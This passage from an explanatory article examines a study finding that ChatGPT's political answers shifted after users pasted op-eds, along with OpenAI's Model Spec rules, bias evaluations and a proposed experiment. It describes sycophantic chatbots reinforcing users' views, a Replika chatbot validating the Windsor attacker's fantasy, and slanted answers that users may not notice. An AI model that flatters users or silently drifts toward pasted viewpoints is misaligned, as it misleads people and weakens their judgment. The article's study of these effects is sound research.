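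| Hackenburg and colleagues | Researchers | Argues for an assigned policy | About 14 minutes | Large shift toward the policy, mostly gone within months |
| Velez and colleagues | The user | Quietly argues against the user's view | Eight weeks | About 1 percentage point |
| Hruschka and Appel | Researchers | Argues against the user's most polarized view | One short chat | Less extreme |

Effects are large when researchers have people discuss politics with a chatbot, and tiny when people use a chatbot as they please. The direction of the effect depends on whether the chatbot supports or opposes what the person already thinks. None of these experiments covers the feared case, in which a user brings up the same subject for weeks and the chatbot increasingly agrees.

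### Would the two push each other further?

*The echo chamber in your pocket*, an article from the United Nations University, describes how such a loop could work. A user has a hunch and the chatbot agrees, so the user grows more confident and proposes a bolder version, and the chatbot agrees again. The article cites a mathematical model in which this spiral is "structurally guaranteed", however skeptical the user is at the start.

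The reasoning is easiest to follow with numbers. A rational person who treats each agreement as evidence will update their odds like this:

odds after *n* agreements = starting odds × (chance of agreement if the idea is true / chance of agreement if it is false)ⁿ

Suppose a user gives an idea a 10% chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 9. They assume ChatGPT would agree with it 80% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were false. Each agreement then multiplies the odds by 0.8 / 0.6, or about 1.33. After 10 agreements the user gives the idea a 66% chance, and after 20 a 97% chance.

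The guarantee depends on the model's assumptions. If the chatbot agrees equally often with true and false ideas, the correct ratio is 1, and a user who knows this won't change their view. Twenty agreements in one chat are also closer to one opinion repeated than to 20 pieces of evidence. But Rathje's participants considered the affirming chatbots unbiased, so the model's naive user may not be rare.

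A loop can also exist and hardly matter. Suppose a one-point move in the user's views shifts the chatbot's answers by *a* points, and a one-point shift in the answers moves the user by *b* points. If something else first moves the user by one point, the total movement is

1 + *ab* + (*ab*)² + … = 1 / (1 − *ab*), as long as *ab* is less than 1

With *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.2, the total is 1.11 points, so the loop adds about a tenth of a point and dies out. The shift grows without limit only if *ab* is at least 1, for instance if each side fully matches the other's movement. That seems unlikely for most people, since even models told to persuade moved people by only about 13 points out of 100.

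These numbers are averages, and *b* could be much higher for someone who is isolated or unwell. Dukić and colleagues cite the man behind the 2021 Windsor attack, who had a long relationship with an AI "girlfriend" on Replika and came to see assassinating Queen Elizabeth II as a moral act. They say the chatbot validated his growing fantasy. The case shows that this can happen, but not what he would have done without the chatbot.

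The feedback loop can build up on the chatbot's side only if memory is on or the user stays in one very long chat. Otherwise, the user has to bring up politics again in each new chat.

### Testing the loop directly

To find out whether the loop is real, researchers would need to follow real users for weeks, let them choose their own subjects and articles, and break the loop for some of them. They could randomly assign people to four groups:

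- **Full loop:** an ordinary chatbot with memory on, which can keep shifting as the user shares more.
- **Frozen shift:** the same chatbot, but after the first week its answers to political questions draw only on what the user shared in that week.
- **No shift:** a chatbot that can summarize an op-ed but answers later political questions without it in the context.
- **No political chat:** people who read the same kinds of articles and use a chatbot only for other things.

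The last group is there because op-eds persuade people too, so a user who becomes angrier after pasting one may be reacting only to the op-ed. Comparing the no-shift and frozen-shift groups would show whether a change in the chatbot's answers affects users at all. If the continuing feedback adds anything, the gap between the frozen-shift and full-loop groups should widen from week to week.

Each week the researchers would survey the users outside the chat. They would also put the same questions to a copy of each user's chatbot, with the same context, so that the testing didn't become part of the conversation. They could then check whether changes in the chatbot come before changes in the user, after them, or both.

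To test whether ChatGPT makes users more extreme, researchers would have to measure extremity separately from direction. If half the users move from 3 to 2 on a seven-point scale and the other half move from 5 to 6, the average score stays at 4, even though the average distance from the midpoint doubles from 1 to 2.

The main obstacle is the number of people a study would need. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, researchers need roughly 2 × 2.8² / *d*² people in each. Detecting the 0.034 difference that Velez and colleagues found would take about 13,600 per group. If researchers also ask about everyone's views beforehand, and those answers have a correlation of 0.8 with the later ones, the number falls to about 4,900. With the same earlier survey, a difference of 0.1 standard deviations would take about 560 per group, so a study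 of ordinary size could detect or rule out a moderately strong loop, but not a very weak one.

This design doesn't require researchers to try to radicalize people, which would be unethical. The full-loop group would use the kind of chatbot that anyone can use at home, and the other groups would be less exposed to the suspected risk.

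## How did OpenAI answer, and how should ChatGPT behave?

OpenAI responded to the study by saying that ChatGPT is "built to follow user instructions within our safety guardrails." Horder quotes only this part, so the company may have said more. That statement explains the results only if someone had instructed ChatGPT to take the op-ed's side. A user who writes "answer as this columnist would" has given that instruction, but one who pastes the column and then asks their own question has not.

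OpenAI publishes fairly detailed rules on what counts as an instruction, and they mostly undercut its reply.

### Is a pasted article an instruction?

OpenAI (2025) sets out these rules in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. The December 18, 2025 version was in force when the study came out. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, that version added principles for users under 18 and otherwise made only minor edits, so the October 27 rules on politics and pasted text probably remained almost unchanged.

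The Spec ranks instructions by authority. The "root" rules rank highest, and nobody can override them. OpenAI's system messages come next, followed by instructions from developers who build products on the models, instructions from users, and then "guidelines", which are weak defaults. Quoted text, attached files and web pages have no authority, and the model should treat any instructions inside them only as information. If a user pastes an article without quotation marks, the model should try to work out where the article begins and ends and treat it as quoted.

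This rule mainly defends against hidden commands, such as a line in a web page telling the model to forward the user's emails. An op-ed contains opinions more than commands, so the rule doesn't settle how much those opinions may influence a later answer.

The rule on objectivity is more useful here. By default, ChatGPT should describe the significant views on a disputed moral or political question, give the strongest arguments for each and take no side. Users can switch this default off only with an explicit instruction. Contextual cues and a user's history can override only guidelines, which rank below this rule. A pasted op-ed is at most a contextual cue, so it doesn't switch the default off.

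Applied to some ordinary messages, the rules seem to work out like this:

| What the user sends | Does it ask ChatGPT to take a side? | What OpenAI's rules call for |
|---|---|---|
| "Write a speech in this columnist's voice" | Yes | A one-sided speech |
| "Summarize this op-ed" | No | A summary that attributes the opinions to the author |
| The op-ed and nothing else | No | A sensible guess at what the user wants, or a question |
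| The op-ed, then "Should the government ban the protest?" | No | A balanced answer, which may discuss the op-ed's arguments |
| The op-ed, then "I agree with all of it. Should the government ban the protest?" | No | The same balanced answer, perhaps acknowledging the user's view |

The last row follows from a separate rule against sycophancy, under which the model "should not change its stance solely to agree with the user".

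OpenAI's reply has some support in the Spec. When it's unclear whether a user has changed the subject, the model should assume the earlier context still matters, if that is plausible. A question about banning protests right after an op-ed on protests is probably a follow-up, so it would be strange to ignore the op-ed. But ChatGPT can discuss the op-ed's argument without adopting it.

The rules also allow ChatGPT to write a good deal in support of authoritarian views when a user asks for it. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user requests an argument for why Stalin was a good leader, and the approved answer provides one while noting that his regime killed millions. If NCRI had asked for the op-ed's viewpoint in its prompts, ChatGPT would have been working as intended.

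### When a higher score means a more neutral answer

A questionnaire makes the model choose a side, even though it isn't supposed to have one. OpenAI's Model Spec covers a similar case, in which a user insists that the model pick a side in a debate. In the approved reply, the model flips an imaginary coin, which lands on "YES".

Suppose ChatGPT normally rates its agreement with the statement that the government should ban disruptive protests at 2 out of 7, but rates it at 4 after reading an op-ed. Its authoritarianism score has risen by two points, but 4 is the neutral answer, and on a disputed policy it is arguably closer to what OpenAI wants than 2. A rise from 4 to 6 would also be two points, but it would clearly break the objectivity rule.

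OpenAI makes an exception to neutrality for fundamental human rights violations, such as genocide and slavery. It wants its models to say plainly that these are wrong. If a statement endorsed such a violation, a move from 2 to 4 would be a failure. Anyone interpreting NCRI's scores would therefore first have to separate statements about contested policies from those about serious abuses, and look at where ChatGPT's answers ended up as well as how far they moved.

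### The October 2026 version

OpenAI reorganized the Spec on October 29, 2026 around five values. Its models should be faithful to what people intend, do as little harm as possible, be honest and open, help people make their own decisions, and act with care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgment when instructions don't cover a situation. This makes pasted op-eds a harder problem, because a model that infers more from its context has more chances to infer the wrong thing from an article.

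The new version has a subsection on this, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as guidance on how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform the model's understanding of what people want. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, summarizes the advice as using what you know about the user without overgeneralizing from it or letting it override the details of a request. ChatGPT shouldn't conclude from one op-ed about protests that the user wants conservative answers about schools.

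According to Mowshowitz, the model should also use such information silently or naturally where it can. This is convenient when ChatGPT remembers that a user is vegetarian and leaves chicken out of a recipe. It is riskier with politics, because the user may see no sign that an article has affected the answer.

OpenAI warns that a model fails its users if it "optimizes for immediate approval" or "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". So when a user pastes in an op-ed, ChatGPT shouldn't flatter them by agreeing with the article or assume they need to be talked out of its views.

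The honesty rules in the 2025 version forbid intentionally untrue statements and deliberate omissions, but these prohibitions don't cover a slant that nobody intended. Newsroom America reports that honesty in the new version includes being truthful about what the model does. But if a user asks whether the op-ed influenced an answer, ChatGPT may have no reliable way to tell.

Mowshowitz found the new Spec "philosophically and practically similar" to the old one, so which version applies probably doesn't change the verdict on OpenAI's reply. The Spec is a statement of aims. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German guide to the update, notes that OpenAI says its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect" it.

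### How OpenAI measures political bias

OpenAI built its own test to measure how far ChatGPT falls short of these aims on politics. *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has a neutral version, a mildly liberal one, a mildly conservative one, and two emotionally charged ones. The neutral question about the US border asks about its role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The charged conservative version begins "Our country is being invaded" and asks why the military isn't making the border safer.

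OpenAI then has a model, GPT-5 thinking, grade each answer for five kinds of bias:

- **User invalidation:** dismissing the user's viewpoint, for instance by putting their words in scare quotes.
- **User escalation:** repeating and amplifying the political stance in the question.
- **Personal political expression:** presenting political opinions as the model's own.
- **Asymmetric coverage:** emphasizing one legitimate view over others when the user hasn't asked for a one-sided answer.
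- **Political refusals:** declining to discuss a political question without a good reason.

The grader combines these into a score from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. The grading is strict enough that even the reference answers OpenAI wrote didn't score zero. OpenAI gives worst-case scores of 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3, both older models. If the 30% reduction it announced for GPT-5 applies to those two figures, the new scores would be roughly 0.07 to 0.10.

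OpenAI found little or no bias on neutral and mildly slanted questions, and a moderate amount on charged ones. The bias on charged questions usually took the form of personal opinions, one-sided coverage or escalation. Charged liberal questions increased bias more than charged conservative ones.

These results make NCRI's finding more plausible, because heated political language in the prompt made OpenAI's models less balanced. The effect was smaller in GPT-5 than in its predecessors, but it was still present. OpenAI also states the standard it wants to meet: "Model objectivity should be invariant to prompt slant". The model may match the user's tone, but its reasoning, facts and coverage of each side should stay the same. ChatGPT fails that standard if an op-ed makes its answers to a separate question more authoritarian.

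### Would OpenAI's test catch the shift?

OpenAI's test probably would not reliably detect the effect the study reported. OpenAI's example prompts are all short questions with no article attached, so the test covers slanted questions but not neutral questions that follow a slanted text.

Adding op-eds wouldn't be enough, because the score doesn't show which way an answer leans. If ChatGPT's answer leaned slightly left without an article and right by the same amount after a conservative op-ed, it might score 0.1 both times.

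The grader is a problem too. If it is given the op-ed along with the answer, it may treat a one-sided answer as what the user wanted. Because the grader is also a language model, the op-ed might shift its judgments in the same direction as the answers it is grading.

OpenAI's most reassuring figure comes from applying the same method to a sample of ordinary ChatGPT traffic. It estimated that less than 0.01% of responses showed any sign of political bias. But most people aren't asking about politics. Suppose one response in 2,000 answers a political question after the user has pasted in an op-ed, and the op-ed slants a tenth of those answers. Only 0.005% of all responses would be slanted, which is within OpenAI's figure, even though people who pasted in an op-ed would get a slanted answer one time in ten.

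OpenAI could adapt its test fairly easily. It could ask each of the 100 neutral questions once with no article, once after a left-wing op-ed and once after a right-wing one, which would give 300 answers per round. A grader that never sees the op-eds would rate how far each answer leans and in which direction. Any consistent difference between the three sets would be the effect of the op-eds.

OpenAI's results have also drawn criticism from the right. MRC Free Speech America (2025), part of a conservative media watchdog, cites an American Enterprise Institute study in which ChatGPT rated left-leaning think tanks more favorably than right-leaning ones. It also complains that ChatGPT blamed the Republican majority for the 2025 government shutdown and the Republican minority for the one in 2013. The second complaint is weak, since Republicans controlled the House in 2013 and the two answers don't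 contradict each other. But the criticism exposes a gap in OpenAI's test, which left out web search. ChatGPT would probably need search to answer questions about a current shutdown.

### Testing other models

Researchers can no longer repeat the study on the same version of ChatGPT that ordinary users had at the time. OpenAI removed GPT-5 from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, though it left API access unchanged at the time. It also updated GPT-5.2 Instant twice. On January 22, the day the study came out, it made the model's default personality more conversational and better at adapting its tone to the context. On February 10, it made the model's responses "more measured and grounded in tone". Either update could have changed how strongly an op-ed affects the answers.

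Rerunning the study on newer models would be more useful, ideally with the same op-eds and questions for OpenAI's models, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The companies train their models differently, so a result for one company's models is weak evidence about the others.

Anthropic tests whether Claude and other models handle paired political prompts even-handedly, which is different from what NCRI's study measured. *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that Anthropic had GPT-5 regrade a sample of 250 prompts to check its own graders. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed when one of the two responses sounded helpful and neutral but didn't engage with the request. An automatic grader in a rerun of NCRI's study could make the same mistake if ChatGPT argued a case fully after one op-ed and gave a bland non-answer after another.

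### Following the user or holding steady

There is a good case for letting users choose the perspective ChatGPT works from. People paste op-eds because they want to edit them, rebut them or understand why others agree with them, and a chatbot that kept returning to a middle position would be bad at helping with any of these. OpenAI also argues, on grounds of autonomy, that if it trained its models to obey only the instructions it considered good for society, it would be making moral decisions for an enormous number of people. A neutral stance also requires somebody to decide which views deserve consideration. OpenAI concedes in the Spec that its models may stay neutral on subjects where some people see a clear wrong.

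The case for a steady stance is that people often share articles they don't agree with. A student who pastes an op-ed she hates and then asks about crime rates should get the same facts as everyone else. Users may also prefer a steady stance. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes research by Andrew Hall and two coauthors in which people overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. A small change to the prompt made many models more neutral, and more users trusted the result. But trust is a poor measure of neutrality, because participants in Rathje's experiments considered a chatbot unbiased when it affirmed their own views.

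Autonomy is the most persuasive argument for following the user, but it applies to instructions, and pasting an article isn't an instruction. Staying balanced by mistake is also easier to fix than drifting toward the columnist's view by mistake. A user who wanted that view will notice and can ask for it in one more sentence, while a user who wanted a balanced answer may never notice the drift. So ChatGPT should stay balanced unless the user asks for a viewpoint, which is roughly what OpenAI's rule about explicit instructions already requires.

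The difficult part is knowing when a request to write in someone else's voice has ended. Suppose a user asks for a speech in the columnist's voice, then asks for a stronger ending, and then asks whether the columnist is right. ChatGPT should still use the columnist's voice for the second request but not for the third. When it isn't obvious whose view ChatGPT is giving, it could remove most of the confusion by writing "The columnist would argue that..."

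### What users can do

The easiest precaution is to use a new chat with memory off for an unrelated question. Telling ChatGPT to ignore the article is less reliable, because GPT-4o's ratings of Putin still shifted after the researchers told it to disregard the essay.

A new chat doesn't help when the question is about the op-ed itself. In that case, it makes sense to ask for the strongest arguments on both sides, with the evidence for each, and compare them. If one side gets five specific facts and the other gets two vague sentences, the user can ask for more detail on the second. The imbalance matters because one-sided facts were the main thing that changed people's attitudes in Rathje's experiments.

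It may also help to say who wrote the article and leave out any hint of approval or disapproval, which gives ChatGPT less to agree with. A user who wants the columnist's opinion should ask for it directly, to make clear whose opinion the answer contains.

Anyone who suspects that an op-ed has affected ChatGPT's answer can run a small version of the experiment by pasting that op-ed into one new chat and an op-ed from the other side into another, then asking the same neutral question in both. ChatGPT's answers vary by chance, so it's worth repeating this three or four times before concluding that the op-ed changed the answer.
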